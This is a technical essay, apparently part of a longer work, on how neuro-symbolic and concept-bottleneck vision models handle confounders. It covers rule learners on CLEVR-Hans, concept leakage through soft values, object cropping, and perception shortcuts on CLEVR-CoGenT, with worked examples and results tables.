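Gradient descent has preferences of its own, and they have little to do with length. A linear classifier shows this in the simplest case. Let x₁ be the intended feature and x₂ the confounder, both +1 or −1 and always equal in training. The classifier receives x₁ at ordinary strength and x₂ multiplied by a factor *s*, so its score is w₁x₁ + w₂·s·x₂. Since the two inputs always have the same sign, every training step changes w₂ by *s* times as much as w₁. If both weights start at zero, w₂ = s·w₁ throughout, and

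score = w₁(x₁ + s²x₂)

The intended feature alone would have been enough to fit the data, but the classifier also uses the confounder. At s = 2 the confounder counts four times as much as the intended feature, so it determines the output in every test case where the two disagree. At s = 1 the two cancel out in those cases, and the classifier favors neither class.

For a network that reads pixels, colour is probably a strong input of this kind, since a few pixels reveal it, while shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels. In a table of symbols, each attribute is a single entry, so colour is no stronger than shape. This might partly explain why the neuro-symbolic model had a smaller gap than the convolutional network on CLEVR-Hans3. However, a set transformer is far from linear, and nobody has isolated this effect.

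When the confounder identifies the class by itself, a search for short rules and gradient descent both tend to choose the shortcut. When the confounder is an extra condition, the rule search drops it, while gradient descent keeps it as additional evidence. That fits the set transformer's behaviour on class 1, where it relied on gray but still recognised many cubes of other colours.

The two preferences can lead to different results even without a planted confounder. Kandinsky patterns are pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles, sorted by rules such as "two objects are close together". *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo et al., 2023) compared several learners on four of these patterns, with 20,000 training images per pattern. A convolutional network scored between 50% and 55% on new images, close to chance. A small neural network given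 an object detector's output scored between 73% and 99%. Two systems that search for explicit logical rules, αILP and NEUMANN, used the same type of detector and scored 100% on all four patterns.

In an earlier comparison on six patterns, *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (Shindo, Dhami and Kersting, 2021) reports that a convolutional network and a network with an object detector both scored 100% on the training images of every pattern. On new images, the convolutional network scored between 51% and 57%, and the network with an object detector scored between 51% and 98%. Many functions fit the training images, and gradient descent produced ones that did not generalise.

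However, the rule learners were helped by a vocabulary that included ready-made relations such as "same shape" and "close by". When "close by" is a single symbol, a rule that needs it is only one condition long, so the designers had already made the correct rules short. The comparison shows that the prior matters a great deal, but this prior was partly written for these tasks.

### Supplying the rules: NSFR

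The most direct way to settle the choice is to have a person supply the rules instead of having the model learn them, as in Shindo, Dhami and Kersting's Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoner (NSFR). NSFR uses the same type of pretrained perception module as the 2021 neuro-symbolic model. It converts the module's output into facts with probabilities, such as "object 1 is a cube" with probability 0.97, then applies the rules to these facts to compute the probability of each class.

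On CLEVR-Hans3, NSFR scored 98.18% on the confounded split and 98.40% on the unconfounded one. On CLEVR-Hans7, it scored 93.60% and 92.19%. The confounded labels played no part in forming NSFR's rules, so they could not have introduced a shortcut into those rules. Shindo and colleagues therefore claim robustness to confounding only when the correct rules are available.

The result is still a useful measure of what the perception module makes possible. On the unconfounded split of CLEVR-Hans3, NSFR scored 7 points higher than the 2021 model, even after that model had been corrected with human feedback. One likely reason is that an explicit rule checks only a few attributes of two objects, so a mistake about any other object usually doesn't affect the class. A set transformer reads the whole table, so an error anywhere in it can.

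On CLEVR-Hans7, by contrast, the 2021 model, which learned its own rules, beat NSFR by about 3 points on the confounded split and lost by only about one on the unconfounded split. Some of the seven rules require several objects at once, or depend on whether an object is to the left, right or front. Shindo and colleagues trained detectors for these spatial relations separately, on 10,000 positive and negative examples for each. A rule that requires five small objects in certain colours can fail because of a single perception error, whereas a network that adds up evidence can tolerate it. The correct rules cut the confounding gap from 5.91 points to 1.41 but barely raised accuracy on unconfounded images.

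### Learning the rules: αILP and NEUMANN

αILP and NEUMANN are the more interesting test, because they learn their rules from the confounded data. Both perform inductive logic programming in a form that allows training by gradient descent. They start from a very general rule, "the image contains two objects", and generate more specific versions by adding one condition at a time. They keep the promising versions and refine those further. At the end they give every candidate rule a weight and adjust the weights to reduce the classification error. After training, one rule has nearly all the weight for each class, so people can simply read it.

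The two systems differ mainly in speed and memory. αILP scores each candidate rule separately, while NEUMANN scores all of them in one pass by computing how the error would change if each rule's weight increased. Their accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 is almost the same:

| Model | Origin of the rules | Confounded split (%) | Unconfounded split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuro-symbolic model from 2021 | learned by a set transformer | 98.55 | 81.71 |
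| NSFR | supplied by people | 98.18 | 98.40 |
| αILP | learned by search | 97.5 | 97.52 |
| NEUMANN | learned by search | 96.67 | 97.43 |

Neither rule learner shows a drop, but this could have happened without any real protection against shortcut learning. The learners might have seen unconfounded images, their rule templates might have excluded the confounders, or images from other classes might have contradicted the gray rule.

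αILP generated its candidate rules from 500 positive examples per class, taken from the confounded validation split. Shindo and colleagues also used that split to decide how many search steps to allow. Only the perception module was trained on unconfounded images, during its pretraining on the original CLEVR scenes.

The templates also allowed rules that use the confounders. Shindo and colleagues list the conditions that the search may add, and these cover the colour, shape, material and size of either object, so "gray" was available for the cube and "metal" for the sphere. The learners could have produced the gray rule but didn't. NEUMANN learned the intended rule for classes 1, 2 and 3. Its rule for class 1 is "a large cube and a large cylinder", with no colour, and its rule for class 2 is "a small metal cube and a small sphere", with no material for the sphere.

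The images of other classes contradict neither rule. Extra objects in a scene are not allowed to complete another class's rule, so no image of class 2 or 3 should contain both a large cube and a large cylinder, whatever their colours. The NSFR result supports this. NSFR applied supplied rules that worked for cubes of all colours, and its total error on the confounded split was less than 2%, so any exceptions must be rare. The general rule and the gray rule therefore fit the labels equally well, as in the worked example, and which one was learned depended on the learner's preference.

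In the class 2 training images, the small cube and the small sphere are always metal, so the rule "a small cube and a small metal sphere" accepts all of them. This rule has five conditions, the same number as the intended rule, so length can't decide between them. But an image of another class can contain a small rubber cube and a small metal sphere, because that combination doesn't satisfy the intended rule, and any such training image rules out the alternative. The training data was therefore probably enough to exclude it, and the prior was needed only to reject the longer rule in which both objects must be metal.

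Shindo and colleagues attribute the robustness of both systems to how they limit the search. They start with a small number of steps and increase it only until accuracy on the validation split is good enough. Since each step makes rules more specific, this favours the most general rule that works. Although the validation images can't show that gray is irrelevant, the general rule already scores well on them, so the search stops there.

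The step limit may not be the whole explanation. The published settings for αILP allow five, six and seven steps for the three classes, while the intended rules have four, five and six conditions. If every step adds a condition, the search could only just reach the gray rule in its last step, and the final training of the weights would have to reject it. NEUMANN multiplies the probabilities of a rule's conditions, which may help. If the perception module is 98% sure that a cube is gray, the gray rule's score on that image is 2% lower than the general rule's. Over 3,000 class 1 images, this consistently favors the rule with fewer conditions, though not by design. On images from other classes, an extra condition can be useful. If a small cylinder looks as though it might be large, the extra condition lowers a score that should be low. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

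The accuracy figures for αILP and NEUMANN are not directly comparable with the 2021 model's. They are averages over three yes-or-no problems, one per class, while the 2021 model had to choose among three classes. If the negatives in each problem are all the images of the other two classes, an image that the 2021 model misclassifies counts as an error in two of the three problems. Its accuracy on unconfounded images would then be about 87.8% instead of 81.71%, and the rule learners' advantage would be nearer 10 points than 16.

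Shortcuts are also hard to detect on this scale. A learner that required a gray cube for class 1 and a metal sphere for class 2 would miss seven eighths of the positives in one problem and half in another, but still average about 85%. The scores of over 97% rule out such a learner, and the printed rules are even better evidence because the confounders do not appear in them.

αILP and NEUMANN therefore behave as the calculation predicts when the confounder is an extra condition. The calculation predicts a much worse result when the confounder is enough by itself to classify the training data. On one of ConCon's disjoint tasks, the same search would find "something blue" in its first step and stop there, because that rule would be almost perfectly accurate on a confounded validation split.

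### NeSyGPT: rule search with weaker symbols

Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, tested a rule learner under less favourable conditions. Their system, NeSyGPT, uses BLIP for perception, a model that had already learned from large collections of images and text. They trained it further to answer the question "what does the image contain?" with a list of objects and their attributes. A symbolic learner then searches for the set of rules *H* with the lowest score:

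score(H) = |H| + Σ penalties of the examples that H gets wrong

Each condition and each conclusion adds 1 to |H|. The rules with the lowest score are also the most probable ones in the Bayesian calculation if every extra condition halves the prior and the penalty equals log₂((1 − ε)/ε). A penalty of 10 then corresponds to expecting about one example in a thousand to be wrong, and a penalty of 1 to expecting one in three.

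Cunnington and colleagues used a penalty of 10 for their other tasks and 1 for CLEVR-Hans, where they had more examples and wanted a shorter, more general result. The choice matters when perception makes mistakes. For example, a class 3 image might contain a large blue cube and a small cylinder. If perception misclassifies the cylinder as large, the general rule for class 1 wrongly accepts the image, while the gray rule rejects it. With a penalty of 10, this mistake outweighs the one point that the general rule saves by leaving out "gray", so the learner would switch to the shortcut unless other errors counted against the shortcut. With a penalty of 1, it would take two such images to cause the switch.

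A low penalty is a disadvantage if the confounder identifies the class by itself, so no setting is best for both kinds of confounder. The rule "something gray" is three conditions shorter than the general rule, so at a penalty of 1 the learner would keep it until it had seen four counterexamples, whereas at a penalty of 10 it would drop it after one.

Cunnington and colleagues compared NeSyGPT with αILP on the unconfounded split of CLEVR-Hans3. They trained the perception modules either on the 70,000 original CLEVR images or on the 9,000 confounded training images of CLEVR-Hans3, and gave the rule learners 250 or 500 labelled examples of the task:

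| System | Training images for perception | Accuracy with 250 task examples (%) | Accuracy with 500 task examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| αILP | 70,000 CLEVR | 95.05 | 97.52 |
| NeSyGPT | 70,000 CLEVR | 98.53 | 98.53 |
| αILP | 9,000 CLEVR-Hans3 | 49.92 | 48.08 |
| NeSyGPT | 9,000 CLEVR-Hans3 | 86.29 | 86.91 |

When its perception was trained on the original images, NeSyGPT learned rules that were 100% accurate from 250 examples. It is a third rule learner that avoids the CLEVR-Hans shortcuts when its symbols are good. It uses a different search method from the other two and explicitly penalizes longer rules.

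Both systems got worse when their perception was trained on the confounded images, and αILP collapsed. The confounded set also has only about an eighth as many images as the original CLEVR set, so either the confounders or the smaller amount of data could have weakened perception, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Training on 9,000 of the original CLEVR images would have shown how much of the drop in performance comes from having less data.

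The comparison between the systems in the lower half of the table has a similar problem. BLIP was pretrained on a huge variety of images, while αILP's slot attention module was trained only on the 9,000. The 39-point difference with 500 examples may therefore have little to do with how the two systems search for rules. The scores may also be on different scales. The 97.52% for αILP also appears in the NEUMANN comparison, where it is an average over three yes-or-no problems. If 48.08% is such an average too, αILP did worse than a system that always answered "no", which would score 67% if the negatives were all the images of the other two classes.

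In NeSyGPT, BLIP described every object in a test image correctly in 93.4% of cases after training on the larger set, but in only 41.0% after training on the smaller one. Final accuracy fell much less, to about 87%, because a rule needs only a few of the attributes in a scene. The accuracy of the learned rules also fell, from 100% to 83.1% with 250 examples, and doubling the number of examples raised it only to 83.3%. A preference for short rules was enough to choose correctly among the rules that fit when the symbols were accurate. When the symbols were wrong, the intended rules no longer fit the examples best, so adding examples with the same errors barely helped.

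## Confounders outside the vocabulary: what symbols filter out and what leaks through

How a learner chooses among rules matters only if the symbols can express the confounder. In photographs they often can't, because the confounder may be a background, a watermark or a texture, and a vocabulary of object attributes usually has no symbols for these. Symbols should help most in such cases, because premise 1 holds and no rule over the symbols can refer to the confounder. The confounder can still affect the prediction if it causes perception errors, if the values passed to the reasoning module carry information beyond the concepts, or if a concept in the vocabulary correlates with it.

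### A list with no word for water

Suppose a classifier must distinguish two bird species, A and B, and its vocabulary has a single concept, "dark wings". Four in five birds of species A have dark wings, as do one in five of species B. In the training photographs, every A is in front of water and every B is in front of trees. In the unconfounded test photographs, each species appears equally often in front of water and trees.

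An ordinary network can learn "water means A". That rule scores 100% on the confounded split and 50% on the unconfounded one.

Now suppose a perception module correctly outputs 1 for dark wings and 0 for light ones every time. A light-winged A on water and a light-winged B among trees both become 0, so the reasoning module can't tell them apart. Its best rule is "dark wings means A", which scores 80% on both splits. The confounding gap is therefore zero however the reasoning module learns. Using the list lowers accuracy on the confounded split by 20 points, all of which came from the shortcut.

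*Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a much larger version of this test. Koh and colleagues cut birds of 200 species out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own category of place, so that every black-billed cuckoo, for example, appeared on a forest path in training. On test images with changed backgrounds, the standard network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the three concept models. On the original photographs, the standard network did better, with an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% to 24.3% for the concept models.

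The concept models' error still at least doubled, which could not have happened if the concepts had been correct and their values had carried no extra information about the background. Most of the increase probably came from perception errors. One of the three models had a reasoning module that learned from the true 0/1 concepts, so it could not learn to infer the background from fractional concept values. It did no better than the model whose two parts trained together (both had 48.2% error). Perception got about 7% of the concepts wrong, or 8 of the 112 per image, compared with about 3% on the original photographs.

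*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 58.4% accuracy on the same test, against 51.8% for the best of Koh and colleagues' models. But *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a study of benchmarks for concept models, found that the newer model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its higher score is therefore weak evidence that a concept list filters out confounders. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared standard and concept-based classifiers under several kinds of image change and found that using concepts changed where the model was sensitive but did not make it uniformly more robust.

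### Cutting the object out first

A more direct way to keep the background out is to delete it before classification. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this on photographs, without symbols, in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). A segmentation model outlines every object in the image. For each outline, they paint everything else gray, crop to the object and enlarge it. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, then classifies the result.

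Each image yields several cut-outs, so the method also has to decide which one shows the object. Rubinstein and colleagues tried choosing the cut-out on which five classifiers are most certain on average, and also tried choosing the one that gets the highest probability for the correct label. The second approach can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct label.

| Test | Whole image (%) | Cut-out chosen without the label (%) | Cut-out chosen with the label (%) |
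|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D, background subset | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

"Worst group" means the combination of class and surroundings on which the classifier does worst. The claim of near-perfect accuracy comes from the last column, which is a lenient measure because the classifier in effect gets several attempts at each image and the label is used to pick the best. Rubinstein and colleagues present it as a measure of how well the objects are separated, not as a usable method. Without the label, the gains shrink, and on ImageNet-9 the cut-outs do worse than whole images. Identifying which object the question is about is harder than removing the background, which is now fairly easy, and a symbolic list of all the objects leaves that problem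 to the reasoning module.

Removing the background entirely also matters. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 96.0% with the cut-outs but 89.1% with a variant that kept the whole image and only marked the object for the network (both chosen with the label).

The same method can check how much of a confounding gap comes from the background. The CounterAnimals dataset contains photographs of animals against common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and rare ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower on the rare backgrounds. With the backgrounds painted gray, the difference was still 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the photographs with rare backgrounds are harder for other reasons. If so, less than half of the original gap was due to a shortcut.

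### When the background was useful

Deleting the background also deletes evidence. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) measured this loss. A detector proposes boxes and scores how object-like each one is, and a classifier labels every box. Without using the true label, the method keeps the box with the highest product of the detector's score and the classifier's confidence. A combined version also classifies the whole image and uses the answer with the higher weighted confidence.

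| Test | Classifier | Whole image (%) | Object only (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious (dog breeds, backgrounds change) | ConvNeXt | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |
| ImageNet-A (unusual, difficult photographs) | ConvNeXt | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet validation set | SigLIP2 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Hard ImageNet (objects tied to their scenes) | SigLIP2 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| FungiTastic (species of fungi) | ConvNeXt | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |

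ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and SigLIP2 is a newer relative of CLIP. For the dogs and the fungi, the object-only classifier also trained on cropped images.

Isolating the object helped enormously when the background was misleading, but hurt when the background carried useful information. Fungi grow in particular surroundings, so a photograph's background is evidence about the species. The 17-point loss on Hard ImageNet also happened partly because the detector often chose the wrong region. Janouskova and colleagues found that better boxes would have recovered some of the loss.

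The combined version recovers nearly all of the useful context, but it also brings back the confounder, which lowers the score on Spawrious by 11 points. It decides by confidence, and a classifier that has learned a shortcut can be very confident. Janouskova and colleagues also saw the whole-image score on Spawrious vary a lot between saved versions of the same network, although all of them scored almost perfectly on the validation images.

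Cropping blocks only confounders outside the object. A watermark printed across the bird, or a colour cast on its feathers, stays in the picture. A list of concepts should in principle exclude these too, provided it carries no information beyond the concepts.

### How a soft value carries the background

Many concept models don't pass on 0 or 1. They pass on a probability, known as a soft value. In the example with two species, suppose that dark feathers stand out a little more against water, and the perception module gives these values for "dark wings":

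| | In front of water | In front of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Dark wings | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Light wings | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the module's concept accuracy is 100%. But the four values also encode the background. In training, 0.95 and 0.15 occur only with species A, and 0.85 and 0.05 only with species B. A flexible reasoning module can learn this association, and it then scores 100% on the confounded split and 50% on the unconfounded one, like the network with no concepts.

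Rounding the soft values to 0 or 1 brings back the 80% on both splits. This is a drop of 20 points on the confounded split and a gain of 30 on the unconfounded one. A developer with only confounded validation data will see the drop but not the gain, and may well keep the soft values.

Rounding can also destroy legitimate information. Say the vocabulary has a second concept, "long bill", which is also true of four in five A's and one in five B's. A blurred photograph gets 0.55 for dark wings and 0.02 for a long bill. If these probabilities are calibrated and the two traits vary independently within each species, the odds are more than 3 to 1 for species B. After rounding, the values are 1 and 0, and the two species are equally likely.

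Two papers in 2021 showed that real concept models leak. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted arthritis severity, on a scale from 0 to 3, from knee X-rays, allowing each model only one of ten medical concepts. Predicting from the true value of that concept gave a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80. Models with jointly trained perception and reasoning modules had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, whichever concept they used. Using all ten concepts only reduced the error to 0.42, so a single number labelled with one concept carried almost all the information the model extracted from the X-ray.

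When perception trained on the concept labels alone, the errors stayed much closer to those from the true concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that separate training doesn't fully prevent leakage. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. Because the correct concept values were always 0, they should have given 50% accuracy. The soft values gave 69%, even though perception had not been trained on the task.

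This happens because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts, each defined by a random plane through the space of pixel values. With 100 of these concepts, soft values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92.4% accuracy, and rounded values with 78.3%. Rounding removed much of the information, but a hundred yes-or-no answers can still describe an image quite well.

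### Measuring the leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the idea into a score. Write *c* for a concept's true value, *ĉ* for the predicted value and *y* for the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing *c* reduces it. The concepts-task leakage of one concept is

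CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

In the bird example, H(y) is 1 bit. The true wing colour provides 0.28 bits about the species, while the soft value provides the full 1 bit on the confounded data. The score is therefore 0.72, and rounding the soft value reduces the score to 0.

Parisini and colleagues show why accuracy alone can't replace such a score. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, two soft models both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model was unaffected, but the other ended 67 points below what the true concepts could support because it had learned to rely on the decimals in the predicted values. Stronger training on the concept labels reduced leakage in soft models but never eliminated it, while models with rounded concepts scored close to zero throughout.

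Leakage still occurs in current designs. *Measuring What Matters* reports an average leakage score of 0.05 for a standard concept model, 0.10 for one that passes on a vector for each concept, and 0.11 for a probabilistic one, each from a single training run. These scores are averaged over concepts, so total leakage can be large even when the average is small, if many concepts each leak different information. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the same score in its test suite.

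*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler check. It retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels carry no information about image or class. A model that really predicts through its concepts should then do no better than chance. The paper's own design passed, but an older design that forwards continuous concept activations leaked strongly.

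Neither test shows what information is leaking. A soft value that also carries information about the shape of the bill gets the same score as one that also carries information about the background, and only an unconfounded split distinguishes them.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty on leaked label information. This lowered leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, leaving 70% of it in place, and also improved concept detection. Rounding removes more of the leakage but is a cruder method, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an ad hoc way to limit the information that gets through.

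### What rounding costs on real birds, and what it misses

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how rounding concept values affects accuracy on the bird photographs used to benchmark most concept models. They fitted a simple classifier to a trained model's concept values, once with the soft values and once with rounded ones. When the model had been trained on annotations of each photograph, rounding lowered species accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%. When it had been trained on the more usual labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, rounding lowered it only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

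A small loss from rounding is a warning sign here. With the usual labels, each species has its own fixed list of 112 yes-or-no answers. A perception module that recognises the species by any means, including the background, can output the whole list. Eight such answers are enough to distinguish 200 species, so 112 are more than sufficient. The rounded list then carries the shortcut as a set of perception errors, and premise 3 does not prevent this because premise 2 has failed.

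Saralajew and colleagues estimated how well the concepts alone can predict species by training classifiers on the human annotations of each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the annotations are noisy, with one online worker per image, but it is far below the accuracy of 70% or more usually reported for concept models.

Most of the difference came from how much of the image each concept could draw on. Saralajew and colleagues trained perception modules whose concept values each depended on a single small patch:

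| What each concept value can depend on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the concept values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| one patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| one patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| one patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

This applies the idea of object isolation to each concept separately. At 33 pixels, the concept values carry about as much species information as the human annotations do, but concept accuracy is 5 points lower. The smaller patches cannot show shapes and patterns. The networks also differed in ways other than patch size, and Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the drop as an exact measure of the effect of patch size. The drop also doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because a small patch leaves out the rest of the bird too.

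### Proxies

Even perfect 0/1 concepts can let a confounder through if one of them is correlated with it. Suppose the two-species vocabulary gains the concept "legs visible". This concept describes the bird and is unrelated to its species, but birds on water are mostly swimming, which hides their legs. Say the legs are hidden in 90% of the water photographs and 10% of the others.

In the training data, "legs hidden means A" is now right 90% of the time, while "dark wings means A" is right 80% of the time. A reasoning module that weighs both correctly will use the leg rule whenever the two disagree, so it scores 90% on the confounded split. It scores only 50% on the unconfounded split, where leg visibility is unrelated to species. Adding one harmless-looking and perfectly accurate concept has lowered accuracy on that split by 30 points.

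The earlier proof doesn't apply here, because moving a bird from a branch to a lake changes whether its legs are visible as well as the background. Premise 1 therefore has to exclude proxies as well as the confounder itself, which is much harder to check. Someone can confirm that "water" isn't in a vocabulary by reading it, but to recognize "legs visible" as a proxy, they would need to know what the confounder is and how it changes the rest of the picture.

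Proxies can also form inside the perception module. Saralajew and colleagues traced concept values back to the image patches that produced them and found that models trained on the usual species-wide labels mostly predicted wing, body and tail concepts from the bird's head. The head identifies the species, and the species determines the label of every other part.

Deleting a suspect concept helps only if the reasoning module is then retrained without it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* removed the background concepts from a trained waterbird classifier and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy rose by 40 points on landbirds in front of water but fell by 53 on waterbirds in front of water. The remaining weights had been learned together with the background concepts and didn't work well without them.

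### The price of a small vocabulary

Removing a concept from the vocabulary closes a possible route for a confounder, but it may also remove something that the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows how much accuracy this can lose. With only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species, a model with very little leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with the same concepts and 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%.

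Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is necessary whenever the vocabulary is incomplete, as it nearly always is in practice. He calls the leakage benign if the extra channel supplies the label information that the concepts lack, while the information about each concept stays in its own place so that a person can still correct it. The leaky model responded well to such corrections. It also used the concepts much as the stricter model did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

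This is a good argument for leakage on ordinary data, but it has a problem under confounding. In the two-species example, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the species remain once the wing colour is known. On the training photographs, the background removes all of it. An extra channel can therefore supply the missing label information by encoding only the background, and fully satisfy that part of the definition. The definition does not distinguish a bill shape left out of the vocabulary by mistake from a lake left out on purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks and leaves them aside.

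Restricting the extra channel's input might ease the trade-off. If the channel received only the cut-out bird, it could pass on the shape of the bill but not the lake. It would still admit confounders on the bird itself, and the hidden legs would still indicate water.

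## When perception itself is trained on correlated attributes

Isolating an object does not help when the confounder is another of its attributes, such as a cube's colour. The CLEVR-Hans models largely avoided this problem because their perception module was pretrained on images in which colour and shape varied independently. If colour and shape are correlated in the pretraining images, the module can learn to predict shape from colour. Premise 2 then fails, and the symbols are already confounded when they reach the reasoning module.

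### Two ways to recognise a cube

Suppose a perception module learns from images of labelled objects in which every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. The module can tell the two shapes apart by their edges or by their colours, and both methods give the correct label for every training object. This is the same tie as the one between the general rule and the gray rule, but it now arises inside perception.

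For a network that reads pixels, colour is probably an easier cue than shape. A module that has learned to infer shape from colour will describe a large red cube as "large, red, cylinder". The entry looks normal, so someone who checks the table without the picture has no reason to doubt it.

### CLEVR-CoGenT

The palettes in this example come from CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR that tests models on combinations of attributes they haven't seen. *CLEVR* (2016), which introduced it, calls this arrangement condition A. In condition B, cubes and cylinders swap palettes. Spheres come in all eight colours in both conditions. Models train in condition A, then answer questions about images from both.

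Because there are gray spheres as well as gray cubes, colour alone doesn't determine shape. A perception module has to recognise spheres by their form, but it can still use colour to tell a cube from a cylinder.

Condition B reverses the link between colour and shape instead of breaking it, so it is not quite an unconfounded split. For cubes and cylinders, colour always indicates the wrong shape. If colours were random, about half of these objects would have a colour that their shape had in training, and a module that relied on colour would make about half as many mistakes.

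In the original tests, a convolutional network with an attention mechanism answered 85% of questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly in condition A, but only 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on questions about their material fell only from 90% to 81%, and its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed. The network may have learned to infer colour from shape. It received the question as well as the image, and in condition A the word "cube" narrows the possible colours to four.

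### NS-VQA: the best score on A and the worst on B

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, NS-VQA, whose perception module finds each object and records its size, colour, material, shape and position in a table. A language network translates the question into a short program, such as "select the red objects, select the cubes, count them", and ordinary Python code runs the program on the table. A question about the cube's colour becomes a lookup, so the word "cube" in the question can't suggest a colour.

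Yi and colleagues compared NS-VQA with four neural systems after training on condition A alone. IEP and TbD also follow a program but carry out its steps with neural networks. FiLM uses the question to adjust the features of a convolutional network.

| System | Condition A (%) | Condition B (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional network with attention | 80.3 | 68.7 | 11.6 |
| IEP | 96.6 | 73.7 | 22.9 |
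| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 | 19.5 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 | 23.4 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 | 35.9 |

The system with explicit symbols scored highest on A and lowest on B. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018), published the same year, reports a system with no symbolic table that scored 97.35% on A and 83.50% on B.

Yi and colleagues found that NS-VQA's attribute network had learned to classify shape by colour. A symbolic table may make such a mistake more harmful, because once the table lists a red cube as a cylinder, later steps cannot check the object's shape in the image. The neural systems instead pass on image features that may still contain some evidence of the true shape. Nobody has tested this explanation.

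The choice of labels may also have contributed. For ordinary CLEVR images, NS-VQA's object detector sorts objects into 48 classes, one for each combination of three shapes, two materials and eight colours. If Yi and colleagues used the same classes here, 16 of them, including "red metal cube", had no examples in condition A, so a detector trained on that condition would almost never choose them.

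These systems are now old, but the experiment is still useful because Yi and colleagues went on to change only the perception module's training:

| Perception training for NS-VQA | Condition A (%) | Condition B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| images from A | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| images from A, then fine-tuning on 1,000 images from B | 64.9 | 98.9 |
| images from A, then fine-tuning on 4,000 from A and 1,000 from B | 99.6 | 99.0 |
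| images from A, with shape read from a gray-scale picture | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| original CLEVR images, with no link between colour and shape | 99.8 | 99.7 |

Fine-tuning on condition B alone reversed the shortcut, while fine-tuning on both conditions removed it. The network that translates questions was trained only on condition A in all five rows, so the last row shows that nearly all of the 36-point drop came from perception.

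The gray-scale version needed no images from condition B, but it depended on Yi and colleagues knowing that colour was the confounder. If every cube had been metal and every cylinder rubber, removing colour would have left the confounder visible, because gray-scale images still show which objects are shiny.

The symbolic design did make the problem easier to repair. Yi and colleagues fixed NS-VQA with 1,000 annotated images from B and no new questions or programs. They fine-tuned the neural systems on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from B. FiLM then scored 96.9% on B but fell to 81.1% on A, while TbD did well on both, scoring 96.3% on B and 96.9% on A. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the neural systems, because none of them was fine-tuned on the mixture of A and B that worked for NS-VQA.

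### How wrong shapes pass through a correct rule

A hypothetical perception module always reads size correctly. For a share *q* of cubes and cylinders, it reports the shape paired with the object's colour in condition A, and for the rest it reports the true shape. It therefore makes no mistakes in condition A, but in condition B it gets the shape of each cube or cylinder wrong with probability *q*. Mistakes on different objects are assumed to be independent.

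Suppose the reasoning module has the intended rule, "a large cube and a small cylinder". A scene with just these two objects passes only if perception gets both shapes right, which has probability (1 − q)². If the rule is instead "a large cube and a large cylinder", a scene with just those two objects also passes when perception gets both shapes wrong, because it labels the cube a cylinder and the cylinder a cube. The probability of passing is then (1 − q)² + q².

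| Share of shapes read from colour | "Large cube and small cylinder" recognised in B (%) | "Large cube and large cylinder" recognised in B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
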